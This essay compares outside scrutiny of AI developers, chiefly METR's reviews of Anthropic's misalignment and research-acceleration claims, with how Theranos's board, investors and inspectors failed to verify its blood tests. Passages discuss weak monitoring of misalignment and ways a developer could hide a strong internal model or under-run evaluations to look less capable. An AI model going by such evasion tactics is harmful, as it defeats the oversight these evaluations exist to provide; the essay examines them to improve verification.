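Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) included a long argument about misalignment, in which an AI model pursues aims its developer did not intend. It claimed that the company's models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe and widespread misalignment was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards such as monitoring would probably limit the harm from some other kinds of misalignment.

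In October METR published an outside assessment of this argument. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) described their work as "relatively lightweight". They relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so Anthropic had in effect chosen all the samples. Anthropic also had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but redacted nothing. METR made some minor changes after Anthropic's comments but did not alter its conclusions.

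METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026. METR believed this mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less weight to the safeguards and alignment training. This matters because capabilities were increasing. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect higher risk.

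The internal version contained examples that Anthropic left out of the public one. After seeing them, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so someone who read only the public report would probably have trusted the monitoring too much. METR could correct that impression without publishing the examples, which is the purpose of a confidential review. But the public still cannot judge how serious the examples were, and METR could not search Anthropic's records for more.

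In this review, as with Theranos and Pfizer, an outside expert was reading a document the company had written about itself. But METR's criticism was published with Anthropic's consent, which is evidence that Anthropic will tolerate an unfavorable review. A company with a veto may be less tolerant when a review threatens a product launch or a sale of shares.

### A second assessment, with more access

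METR's next major assessment of Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), dealt more directly with research capability. METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analyzing data.

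| | Misalignment review, published October 2026 | Research assessment, published November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What METR examined | Anthropic's internal risk report | Internal benchmark scores, data on computing and staff, surveys, and about 15 interviews |
| Who chose the evidence | Anthropic | METR made requests, and Anthropic could decline them |
| Whether METR tried unreleased models itself | No | No |
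| What Anthropic could remove | Anything, including the whole review | Any non-public information |
| What Anthropic did remove | Nothing | Most of the evidence that METR found most informative |

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised METR. This is not the same as a research speedup, because models can also improve faster when a company hires more people or buys more chips. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it.

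Part of the estimate came from an index combining many benchmarks, on which Anthropic's progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, pointed out that the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offered two possible reasons for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

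Readers cannot settle this for themselves, because METR's judgment also rested on evidence that Anthropic redacted. Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster. In return, METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR noted that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

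The access did let METR compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote in private. According to Brinsa, Anthropic said publicly in August that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Its central estimate in the private version of the risk report was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

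The public statement may well have been accurate, but someone who read that the factor was below 2 might have pictured 1.3. This is a small example of how a developer can make its models seem less capable without saying anything false, and nobody outside Anthropic could have noticed it without reading both versions. In a separate document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

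METR (2026) had found a simpler problem in the spring, when it reviewed Anthropic's previous risk report, published in February. The company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk from automated research was very low, but largely because of evidence that had emerged since the report, including its own tests of the model. Based on the report alone, it would probably have disagreed. Readers would not have learned most of this if METR had said only whether it agreed with the conclusion.

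### What reviewers with access still cannot check

Theranos never sent Clarke a device, and it turned Hunter away. Anthropic gave METR eleven weeks of access to internal evidence after METR had publicly criticized Anthropic's reasoning. A developer that was inventing its results would take a large risk by giving a critic that access, because an interview or a spreadsheet could expose it. Giving critics access is therefore some evidence of good faith, even before they report anything.

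Gyges (2026) argued in September, in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, that METR lacked the independence, staff and authority to act as a real check. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of those companies' staff. Gyges compared this with financial auditing, where an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside.

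METR's published criticism partly addresses the worry about independence, but not the point about authority, because Anthropic decides whether METR gets access and could withdraw it. In October the company began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) stated that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic offered these terms too, though they are better than the ones METR had for the misalignment review.

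Even with a regulator's powers, METR would still have difficulty verifying AI companies' claims. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warned that the science did not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies. Companies do not make standardized safety claims that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control. Cotra was writing about safety, but much the same is true of research capability. The FDA could compare the herpes test's results with those of established tests, but there is no established test for how much an internal model contributes to a year of research.

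A developer with a much stronger model that only a small team used could also leave that model out of the scores it gave an evaluator. Interviews and computing records would make the omission harder to hide, but an evaluator cannot interview everyone, and people outside the small team might not know about the model. An evaluator that has never used the internal models also cannot easily tell whether the developer tested them at full strength. A developer that wanted to look less advanced could run them with little computing time or poor instructions and accurately report the low scores.

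Much of the evidence on Anthropic also concerned tasks with clear answers. A model might improve quickly on those while doing little to help choose research directions, or it might help a great deal with that choice without its benchmark scores reflecting it. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration was due to AI, so more interviews might not have produced a firmer answer.

A review of Anthropic reveals little about developers that have not given outside reviewers access. Anthropic and other companies have signed a White House accord pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators. A company could satisfy that pledge with something like the two-hour meeting in Baltimore or with something closer to Hunter's 50 patients, so outsiders will need to ask each company which it intends.

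## Judging what a distinguished board can vouch for

Pfizer's scientist and the group from Johns Hopkins were outsiders. Directors, by contrast, have a legal duty to look after their company, and people often assume they have examined what it sells. Theranos's directors included two former secretaries of state and a former secretary of defense, whose names an investor could recognize even without being able to assess a blood analyzer.

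### Who sat on the board

The board had 12 members when the *Wall Street Journal* published its first report in October 2015. Reingold (2015) listed them that day in *Theranos' board*.

| Field | Directors |
|---|---|
| Cabinet | George Shultz, Henry Kissinger, William Perry |
| Senate | Sam Nunn, Bill Frist (also a heart-transplant surgeon) |
| Military | Admiral Gary Roughead, General James Mattis |
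| Business | Richard Kovacevich, formerly of the bank Wells Fargo, and Riley Bechtel, formerly of the construction company Bechtel |
| Public health | William Foege, a retired epidemiologist |
| Theranos management | Elizabeth Holmes, Sunny Balwani |

Frist and Foege were the board's only physicians (Kokalitcheva, 2015), and neither specialized in laboratory testing. Reingold pointed out that nobody on the board had formal accounting or auditing expertise, and that six retired officials, with an average age of 80, had no medical or technology experience. The second criticism was a little unfair to Perry, who had a doctorate in mathematics and had founded an electronics company. Theranos replied that its directors included a renowned engineer and a nationally recognized physician, and that it also had a medical advisory board.

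Theranos had sensible reasons to recruit such people. It hoped to sell to the military and had to deal with regulators. Mattis testified that he asked Holmes why she wanted him, since he was "not a medical person", and that she said he could help build elite teams. A general can do that without knowing whether the machine works.

The directors had not come to Theranos independently, either. Shultz joined in 2011, and Fortune (2014) reported that nearly all the other outside directors were introduced to the company through him. Suppose each of ten directors has a 20% chance of noticing a serious problem. The chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%, if they investigate separately, but only 20% if nine of them rely on the tenth.

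### What the directors knew

Mattis joined the board in 2013, after retiring from the Marines, and invested $85,000. He later testified that Holmes had been his only source of information about the technology at the time (Lopatto, 2021, *Elizabeth Holmes ‘Was in Charge’ of Theranos, Says Gen. Mattis*). When he visited the company's headquarters late in 2013, he saw a Theranos analyzer but none of the commercial machines.

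Mattis's first board meeting seemed to give him sources other than the company. O'Brien and Iyengar report in *Former Defense Secretary James Mattis invested $85,000 in Theranos* that the 89-page presentation had a slide headed "Validation of Theranos", which quoted the Johns Hopkins summary. Mattis took this as support from "respected third parties". But the Johns Hopkins scientists had seen only Theranos's own data, so this evidence also came from the company.

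Mattis believed that Theranos had about 2,000 tests and ran them on its own analyzers. He did not recall hearing that its device could run only a few, or that other companies' machines ran most of the tests. He said that knowing this "would have tempered my enthusiasm significantly". On cross-examination he agreed that he had no scientific, engineering or clinical-laboratory expertise and depended on others to evaluate the technology, according to the Elizabeth Holmes Case Archive.

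Holmes testified that the whole board agreed in 2013 to keep the modified machines secret, which suggests that the directors knew more than this. Mattis's evidence alone does not refute her, because he may have joined after the discussion and his memory was poor on some points. For example, he said he was paid $50,000 a year as a director, but documents showed it was $150,000.

Testimony from other directors also makes it unlikely that the board understood how much Theranos relied on other companies' machines. Shultz testified in 2017 that he had assumed the company used its own technology and "didn't probe into it". Roughead said in his deposition that he knew Theranos sometimes used other companies' machines, but learned only from the press that the use was "extensive" (Bloomberg, 2017). Axios (2017) quoted the deposition less fully and summarized it as matching Shultz's account.

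An email from Kovacevich is better evidence, because he wrote it at the time. After the *Journal*'s report, he asked Holmes and the other directors whether he was right that Theranos tested vein samples on "lab-like equipment" and used the Edison only for FDA tests. A director who had been fully briefed in 2013 probably would not have needed to ask. Holmes replied that the company was moving between regulatory standards, but did not tell him that the Edison could not run most of the tests.

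Holmes may have told the directors that Theranos had altered some commercial machines and wanted to protect the method, without saying how many tests depended on those machines. Her testimony would then be partly true, but the directors would still have been badly misinformed.

The directors could have found out more. Theranos was a Delaware corporation, and Delaware law lets directors examine a company's records for any purpose reasonably related to their job. Roughead said he didn't have the information to tell whether the allegations were true, according to MedCity News, but he could have demanded a list of the tests and of the machines that ran them. Mattis agreed at trial that Theranos had urgently needed independent blind testing, and said that to his knowledge nobody completed any while he was a director. Axios reported that by March 2017 the company had still not commissioned an outside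 investigation of the allegations.

Shultz had even heard about the laboratory's problems from his grandson Tyler, but he believed Holmes.

### Holmes's control of the votes

Shareholders normally elect a company's directors, who can dismiss its chief executive. In 2013 Theranos asked its shareholders to approve new shares for Holmes that carried 100 votes each, according to Keown (2015), in *Columnist Reveals Letter That Shows Theranos CEO May Have Tried to Take…*. Ordinary shares carried one vote each. Someone whose 100-vote shares made up 1% of all shares could outvote the other 99%, by 100 votes to 99, and Holmes held far more than 1%.

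Carreyrou's *Bad Blood* put Holmes's share of the votes at 99.7% and reported that the board could not reach a quorum without her. Shultz testified that the directors never took votes because voting would have been pointless. Holmes kept this control until March 2018, when she agreed to exchange her super-voting shares for ordinary ones in a settlement with the SEC, according to the SEC's *Elizabeth Holmes, et al. and Ramesh "Sunny" Balwani* (2018).

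The directors could not have removed Holmes against her will, even if they had learned how few tests the Edison ran, and she could have replaced any of them. But they could have resigned and said why, or gone to a regulator. A public resignation by Kissinger or Mattis would probably have alarmed investors more than any board vote.

Earlier directors had more formal power but did not use it effectively. Avie Tevanian, a former head of software at Apple, raised questions as a director about the product and the company's direction. He told ABC News that problems are normal in an unfinished product, "but the problem was, it never got any better". Holmes began to ignore him and then had another director ask him to resign, according to Good Morning America. In 2008, after two executives warned that revenue projections were unrealistic, the board decided to replace Holmes as chief executive. *Bad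 Blood* describes how she talked the directors out of it in a meeting of about two hours. She then fired both executives.

In late October 2015 Theranos cut its board from 12 members to five. It moved both physicians, along with Shultz and Kissinger, to an advisory "board of counselors". In April 2016 it appointed scientific advisers who included several past presidents of the American Association for Clinical Chemistry. These advisers had the expertise to question the Edison's results, but Theranos had already been selling tests for two and a half years.

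### How the names reassured investors

The directors' reputations helped Theranos raise money through personal contacts. Daniel Mosley, Kissinger's lawyer, invested about $6 million in 2014. He also introduced the company to wealthy families he worked for, including the DeVos family, whose investment firm put in about $100 million. A family that heard of Theranos this way could reasonably have assumed that Kissinger or Mosley had already checked it.

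Lisa Peterson, who handled the investment for the DeVos firm, testified that the firm had been careful not to go around Holmes and upset her because it feared losing the chance to invest. Walgreens had similarly worried about losing the deal to CVS. Famous directors can add to this fear by making an investment seem exclusive.

Other investors looked harder. Partner Fund Management, which specialized partly in health care, spent two months investigating Theranos before it invested $96.1 million, according to Fortune (2016). It later sued Theranos, alleging that Holmes and Balwani had lied to it. The fund had enough time to ask good questions, but many of the answers came from Holmes and Balwani, who had the most to hide. Brian Grossman, who worked at the fund, could not easily check their claim about military revenue, for example.

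An investor could have learned more by asking one of the famous directors what he had personally seen. Mattis could truthfully have said he had seen a small box and a set of slides.

### Three tests for a board

The Theranos board failed in three ways that an outsider can look for elsewhere:

- **Relevant expertise.** At least some directors should know enough to recognize a bad answer. For a claim about AI research, this means experience of running experiments on AI models, which is different from experience of selling software.
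- **Information that does not come only from management.** Directors should be able to question staff in private, see original records and hire their own experts.
- **Power to act.** Directors should be able to stop a project, correct a public statement or replace the chief executive, and the chief executive should not be able to remove them for trying.

A board needs all three. Tevanian had some relevant expertise but not enough power. In 2008, the directors had power and a warning from staff, but they accepted Holmes's reassurances.

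### How three AI developers compare

Leading AI developers have quite different governing bodies, and their own documents show how each one is meant to work.

| | Expertise | Information | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A machine-learning professor, Zico Kolter, chairs its Safety and Security Committee | The committee can demand reports from management | A nonprofit foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them, and the committee can halt a model's release |
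| Anthropic | Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, is an AI researcher, but most trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust come from other fields | Outside evaluators' published reviews supplement what management provides | The trust can choose a majority of the directors |
| Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind | Its chair, John Hennessy, is a leading computer scientist | Outside auditors check its accounts, but not its research speedups | Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half of the votes |

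OpenAI does well on expertise. Kolter is a professor at Carnegie Mellon University who sits on the foundation's board and can observe the company's board meetings. Another member of the committee, Paul Nakasone, ran the National Security Agency. Like Mattis, he is a retired general, but his experience is directly relevant to protecting model weights from spies. It is less relevant to judging whether a model has doubled the speed of research.

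The committee's information is harder to judge. When OpenAI made the committee an independent oversight body in September 2024, it said company leaders would brief the committee on safety evaluations of major releases. Leaders who wanted to mislead the committee could do so by choosing what to include. Staff can offer another view, as Korbak, Wang and Balesni did in their letter, but the three had already lost their jobs by then.

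OpenAI's history also shows that a board's formal power can fail. In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Helen Toner, one of the directors who had voted to dismiss him, later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and that Altman had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. OpenAI's new board answered that an outside law firm had reviewed the dismissal and attributed it to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety. Whichever account is right, the directors had the votes to remove Altman, and one of them, Ilya Sutskever, was OpenAI's chief scientist, but they still could not make the decision last.

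Anthropic created its trust to give people without a financial stake in the company a say over its board. The trustees hold no Anthropic shares with financial value and have mostly worked in areas such as global health, national security and law. Paul Christiano, the AI researcher among the first trustees, left in 2024 for a government post. The trust can choose directors with the technical knowledge its own members lack. However, Anthropic disclosed in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

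Alphabet most resembles Theranos in its voting structure, since Page and Brin hold shares that carry ten votes each. But they need to vote together to have a majority, neither is the chief executive, and Alphabet must report to the SEC as a listed company. Alphabet publishes the founders' voting power every year, whereas Theranos's 2013 letter, according to a *Forbes* columnist cited by Keown, left out how much control Holmes would gain.

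### What directors see of internal research

Under some of these companies' policies, directors can receive evidence about internal research capability. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 treats AI self-improvement as a category of risk. One way to reach that category's highest threshold is a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. To apply this threshold, OpenAI has to measure something close to a fivefold speedup in research. The framework allows the Safety and Security Committee to require information from management, and it allows the board to reverse management's decisions.

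Anthropic's scaling policy of October 2024 called for management to share its capability reports with the board and the trust. One threshold in that policy was the ability to automate the work of an entry-level researcher. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also covers AI research, but it has internal councils review its response plans, so it does not show what reaches Alphabet's directors.

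These documents establish what directors may request or should receive, but not which measurements they have seen or whether anyone told them how many projects were left out of an average. An outsider could ask a developer who calculated its research speedup, and whether its directors have seen that figure and the unsuccessful projects. The developer could answer without revealing any training method.

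The power to halt a release may also be of little use here. A model can accelerate research without being released, so directors would need authority over its use inside the company.

### Would experts be harder to mislead?

An AI researcher on a board would probably know to ask how many times a model had attempted a problem, who had chosen the problem and how much help people had given. Mattis lacked the technical background to be suspicious of one small machine with such a broad range of tests. Pfizer's Shane Weber, a scientist, was much harder to convince.

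Investors with their own AI staff have a similar advantage. Microsoft, for example, can have its own researchers test OpenAI's claims. Under an agreement announced in October 2025, Microsoft also had rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, including models meant only for internal use. It was therefore much better placed to question OpenAI than the DeVos firm was to question Theranos.

However, an expert who sees only selected results can be misled by them, and may be more confident in the mistake than a layperson would be. Expertise in one part of AI also does not always transfer to another. Someone who designs chips may not be able to judge how much a model contributed to a new training method. The people who understand frontier research best have often worked at the leading developers, and may still have friends there or own shares in them.

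A well-informed investor may also keep what it learns to itself. If Microsoft found that a speedup was exaggerated, it could use this in negotiations, but announcing it would lower the value of its own stake. Other investors, seeing only that Microsoft had kept its stake, might take that as approval. Microsoft might also have invested mainly to sell computing power, in which case its investment would be weak evidence about the research claim.

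Understatement is harder for expert directors to prevent, because they might go along with it. Theranos's directors seem to have been misled along with everyone else, but the directors of a developer hiding a fast internal model could know about it and agree that publicity would help rivals or invite regulation. Their expertise would help them recognize the model's importance, but it would not assure outsiders that they would disclose it.

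## Measuring the technology without the company's help

Outsiders need to rely less on a company's directors if they can measure its technology themselves. Two groups checked Theranos in 2015 without needing the company's consent. In July, researchers from the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai, in New York, sent 60 volunteers to Theranos's outlets in Arizona and compared the results they received with those from two ordinary laboratories, but the researchers could not see Theranos's machines. That fall, federal inspectors examined the Theranos laboratory in Newark, California, where they could read the machines' records, though they tested no blood themselves.

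### The inspection of late 2015

Under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA), an American laboratory needs a certificate from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) to test patients' samples. CMS inspectors read a laboratory's procedures and quality-control data and watch its staff work. Nusca (2016) reported that CMS can fine a laboratory up to $10,000 a day, monitor it onsite, suspend its certificate or stop its Medicare payments. CMS can also act against a laboratory that withholds information, so Theranos could not turn inspectors away as it had Kevin Hunter, Walgreens's consultant.

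The inspectors finished their visit on 20 November and received the last important documents on 23 December. According to CMS (2016), the laboratory failed five of CLIA's main requirements, and its failures in hematology put patients in "immediate jeopardy". Under CLIA's rules, this term means that a laboratory must correct its failures at once because they have caused serious harm or are likely to.

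*Theranos May Have Run Blood Tests Despite Problems With Quality* (Groden, 2016) reported that Theranos had kept running a clotting test, which doctors use to set doses of blood thinners, despite erratic quality-control results. Over six months, 81 patients received hematology results without adequate quality control. These findings don't show whether the Edison worked, because hematology covers blood cells and clotting, and the Edison tested for neither.

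The clotting test ran on a Siemens machine. Westgard's *Another thing about Theranos* quotes the inspection report's figures for one of the test's control materials. On 32 of 69 days, the control read more than two standard deviations below its average. On a working analyzer, that should happen on one or two days in 69. Staff did not rerun the control on 23 of those 32 days. On one day in April they ran it six times before it passed, and on one day in September they ran it 12 times without a pass. Repeating a check until it passes makes it almost worthless, because an analyzer that fails half its checks has a 98% chance (1 − 0.5^6) of passing at least one of six.

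These failures show that the laboratory was badly run even when it used equipment that works well elsewhere. They also lend some support to Holmes's claim that the Edison's poor results came from how staff ran the laboratory. Judging the Edison itself requires looking at its own records.

### What the Edison's records showed

*Theranos on the Ropes as Scathing Regulatory Report Is Made Public* (Parloff, 2016) reports that 29% of the quality-control checks on Theranos's own machines in October 2014 fell outside the company's acceptable range. Laboratories commonly set this range at two standard deviations either side of the average, and a working analyzer's results should fall outside it about 5% of the time. Erika Cheung testified that the Edison failed one check in four, which is close to the company's own figures.

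Some tests did much worse than others. Qmed (2016) reported that a test related to testosterone failed 87% of its checks, while one for prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein doctors measure to look for prostate cancer, failed 22% in April and May 2015. Stephen Master, a pathologist who reviewed the figures for the *Wall Street Journal*, found it hard to believe that Theranos had used the machine on patients.

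At Holmes's trial, her lawyer showed Adam Rosendorff, the former laboratory director, an internal Theranos presentation that listed problems with only 11 of more than 600 tests in the first quarter of 2014. Rosendorff agreed that the document showed this but told the court that "something was not squaring up", because he remembered more frequent failures, according to the Mountain View Voice. An outsider who received only the presentation could not have noticed the discrepancy.

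Staff were supposed to stop using a machine that failed a quality-control check, so a failed check does not prove that any patient got a wrong result. But CMS cited days on which the laboratory reported patients' results despite unacceptable checks. Theranos answered with monthly averages, which could not show what happened on those days. The laboratory also had no written quality-control procedure for the Edison until 15 May 2014, eight months after the public launch. It had run some checks before then, but inspectors could not tell what rules it had followed.

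### What a 30% threshold means for one patient

After the inspection, Theranos had to decide which of its past results to withdraw. It based its rule for the Edison on the coefficient of variation, or CV, which measures how much repeated readings of the same material vary:

CV = standard deviation ÷ average × 100%

If an analyzer's repeated readings of the same sample average 100 with a standard deviation of 10, its coefficient of variation (CV) is 10%. If the errors follow a bell curve, about 95% of the readings will fall between 80 and 120. The CV does not show whether the average is right, since an analyzer that always reads 20% too low can have a CV of zero.

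Theranos looked at its control readings in batches of ten and proposed to void patients' results from any period in which the coefficient of variation (CV) exceeded 30%. Suppose a man's true PSA level is 3 nanograms per milliliter, and his doctor investigates any result above 4.

| CV of the analyzer | Range containing about 95% of his possible results | Chance of a result above 4 |
|---|---|---|
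| 10% | 2.4–3.6 | 0.04% |
| 15% | 2.1–3.9 | 1.3% |
| 30% | 1.2–4.8 | 13% |

With a CV of 30%, about one such man in eight would get a false alarm. Two tests on the same man would differ on average by about a third of his true level, even if that level had not changed, so a doctor could easily think a stable patient was getting worse.

A period with a CV of 29% would have passed under Theranos's rule. Some worse periods would have passed too, because ten readings give only a rough estimate of the CV. An analyzer with a true CV of 35% would show a CV below 30% in about a third of ten-reading batches.

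The threshold was also far looser than the company's own standard for approving a test. The plan that inspectors saw at the laboratory limited the CV to 15%, or 20% at the extremes of the range, which matched the established methods Theranos was using for comparison. The version Theranos later sent to CMS allowed 20% and 25%. CMS pointed out that the company had not explained the change. The CVs in the same submission ran from 18.7% to 63.8%, so many tests would have failed either version.

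### The rejected corrections and the voided results

CMS sent Theranos its findings on 25 January 2016 and gave the company until 12 February to show that it had corrected the problems. On 18 March, CMS rejected the company's response. Theranos had cited exhibits that inspectors could not find or found empty. It had stated that "no patient impact is expected" without explaining how it knew. One log had an entry dated 14 January for a quality check of material that arrived on 18 January, and a reviewer had passed the log without comment. Theranos had also listed patients who were due corrected reports but provided no copies.

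Some of this may have been ordinary carelessness under a deadline. Other outsiders can learn more from how CMS read the response. It expected a document to support each assurance, whereas Walgreens and many investors had accepted similar assurances without one.

Kingshuk Das, the new laboratory director, had to review the same data. One of his checks needed no second laboratory. Women have no prostate and should have almost no PSA, but the Edison had detected it in many of them. Holmes suggested that these women might have a rare form of breast cancer, according to NBC Bay Area's *Former Theranos Lab Director Voided All Tests Run on Company's ‘Malperforming' Devices*, but Das did not find this plausible. He concluded that the errors could have affected every test and voided all the Edison's results from 2014 and 2015, going well beyond the 30% rule.

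Huddleston (2016) reported in *Theranos Has Thrown Out Two Years of Blood-Test Results* that Theranos confirmed in May its decision to void two years of Edison results. Dark Daily, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported an estimated 50,000 to 60,000 voided results. According to Managed Care, the laboratory ran about 890,000 tests a year. If its volume was similar in both years, the Edison produced about 3% of its results, which fits the SEC's statement that the vast majority came from other manufacturers' machines.

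By July CMS had revoked the laboratory's certificate, according to RAPS, an association for regulatory professionals. Theranos said in a statement that CMS had made no findings on several allegations in the press, including that the company had cheated on outside accuracy tests and hidden the laboratory that held its own machines. The statement fairly described CMS's report, but an inspector can leave out an allegation because nobody investigated it.

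### What earlier inspectors saw

Inspectors had visited Theranos in December 2013, soon after the public launch, and found only minor problems. They did not examine the Edison. A CMS spokesperson confirmed this to The Verge. Its article, *Theranos’ proprietary tech wasn’t vetted by federal inspectors for two years* (2015), found no mention of the company's own technology in the inspection documents.

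In emails written before that visit and later shown at her trial, Holmes discussed the inspectors' "path" through the building and how to "avoid areas that cannot be accessed". An employee replied that staff would cover the bulletin boards with paper. Rosendorff testified that Balwani allowed nobody in or out of "Normandy", the room with the Edisons, during inspections. When Holmes's lawyer suggested that the company was protecting trade secrets, Rosendorff answered, "Who would pin trade secrets to a bulletin board?" But he also testified that he had not hidden the room and would have shown it to the inspectors if they had asked.

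Inspectors may have had an innocent reason not to ask. Ted Schutzbank, who has inspected laboratories, told The Verge that inspectors commonly ignore equipment used only for research. This is sensible when patients' results come from other machines, but it lets a company keep a machine out of an inspection by labeling it "research", unless the inspector checks the label against patients' records.

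Proficiency testing, the usual outside check on accuracy, did not cover the Edison either. In these tests, an independent organization sends identical samples to many laboratories without telling them the contents, then compares their results. Theranos decided that its machines were too different for this. Instead, its own staff split blood samples between an Edison and a commercial machine and compared the results. This method can be sound, but no outsider chose the samples or saw the readings before Theranos did. CMS later found that Theranos had not followed its own written procedure for these comparisons.

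Theranos told The Verge that it had briefed CMS staff about its technology several times and shown them validation reports. If so, the inspectors had read the company's account of the machine without inspecting the machine itself. When inspectors came two years later, Cheung had already written to regulators about the Edison's failures, so the inspectors had a much better idea of what to look for.

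### The gap for tests a laboratory develops itself

A company generally has to satisfy the FDA before selling a blood-testing kit to other laboratories, unless the kit is low-risk. Theranos kept its machines and sold only the results, so its tests counted as laboratory-developed tests, which a single laboratory designs, makes and uses. The FDA long maintained that it could regulate these tests as medical devices but generally chose not to, according to the Congressional Research Service's *District Court Rules FDA Lacks Authority to Regulate Laboratory Developed Tests* (2025).

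That left CLIA, which governs how a laboratory operates. CMS checks whether the laboratory has evidence that its tests are accurate, but usually after the laboratory has begun testing patients. CLIA inspections do not establish whether a test detects the disease it is supposed to. This arrangement suited hospitals that made small changes to existing tests, but Theranos used it for an entirely new machine and offered the results to the public.

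The FDA issued a rule on 6 May 2024 that would have phased in device regulation of laboratory-developed tests over about four years. Laboratories sued, and on 31 March 2025 a federal court in Texas struck down the rule, holding that these tests are services and that the FDA's power over devices covers only physical products. The government did not appeal, and on 19 September 2025 the agency restored the regulation's old wording, according to the FDA's *Laboratory Developed Tests*.

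Today, a company could therefore do much of what Theranos did without prior FDA review. The FDA still has authority over some parts, including collection devices such as the nanotainer, and over some diagnostic software. New York State also reviews certain laboratory-developed tests before use (Arnold & Porter, *Oversight of Laboratory Developed Tests One Year After ACLA v. FDA*, 2026). A bill that Representative Neal Dunn introduced in May 2026 would confirm that laboratory-developed tests are not devices and give CMS more power to check their validity.

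### The Mount Sinai study

The Mount Sinai researchers needed no legal powers to test Theranos because it was selling to the public. *Evaluation of direct-to-consumer low-volume lab tests in healthy adults*, published by Kidd, Hoffman and colleagues in March 2016, compared Theranos with LabCorp and Quest, the two largest American testing companies. The researchers recruited 60 healthy adults around Phoenix and took all the samples between 27 and 31 July 2015.

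Each volunteer gave blood four times within six and a half hours. The first and last samples came from a vein, and the researchers divided each between LabCorp and Quest. In between, the volunteers visited two Theranos outlets for fingerstick tests. The researchers ordered 22 common measurements for every sample, including cholesterol and counts of several kinds of blood cell.

| | Theranos | LabCorp | Quest |
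|---|---|---|---|
| Samples per person | 2, from a finger | 6, from a vein | 6, from a vein |
| Results outside the company's normal range | 12.2% | 8.3% | 7.5% |
| Missing results | 2.2% | 0.2% | 0% |

The odds of an abnormal result were 1.6 times as high at Theranos as at the other two companies, which could lead healthy people to have unnecessary appointments and further tests. Other Theranos errors could hide a problem. For a person with total cholesterol of 200 milligrams per deciliter, Theranos reported a figure 9.3% lower than the reference laboratories did, while those laboratories agreed with each other to within 1.9%. Someone with a true level of 210 would therefore see about 190 and might wrongly conclude they were below the common warning level of 200.

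CLIA's standard allows a total error of 10% for this test. The consistent difference was nearly that large, even before counting the random error in any one reading.

Theranos's results for triglycerides and red cell counts agreed with those from LabCorp and Quest. LabCorp and Quest disagreed with each other on some measurements, and 15 of the 22 measurements differed significantly among the three companies. A customer who got different white cell counts from Theranos and LabCorp would have had no good reason to blame Theranos. The cholesterol result is stronger evidence against Theranos because LabCorp and Quest agreed with each other and Theranos's results were consistently lower.

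The out-of-range percentages are harder to interpret. Each company set its own normal range, so a company could report more abnormal results by using a narrower range. The volunteers were healthy, so the study does not show how Theranos would have done on very sick patients. The researchers also could not measure how consistent its analyzers' results were, because they never gave Theranos two samples from the same draw.

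The study's most important limit is that nobody outside the company knew which machine had tested each sample. Kidd and colleagues treated every service as a black box and noted that the differences could come from the fingerstick, sample handling, the analyzer or a combination of these. Theranos later told regulators that it had stopped using the Edison in late June 2015, a month before the study. If so, Theranos probably ran the fingerstick samples on modified commercial analyzers, and the study didn't measure how well the Edison worked.

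The study was still a fair test of what customers were buying, and a small group of researchers completed the sampling in a week. Walgreens or a large investor could have paid for something similar when the first stores opened. Before the launch, the drug company Celgene had compared Theranos's results with those of its usual laboratory. Victoria Sung, a former Celgene scientist, testified that "the results did not match up", and Celgene told Theranos in April 2012 that it would keep using standard methods. Like Pfizer's review, Celgene's comparison did not help the public, who learned of it years later.

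### What outsiders can measure at an AI developer

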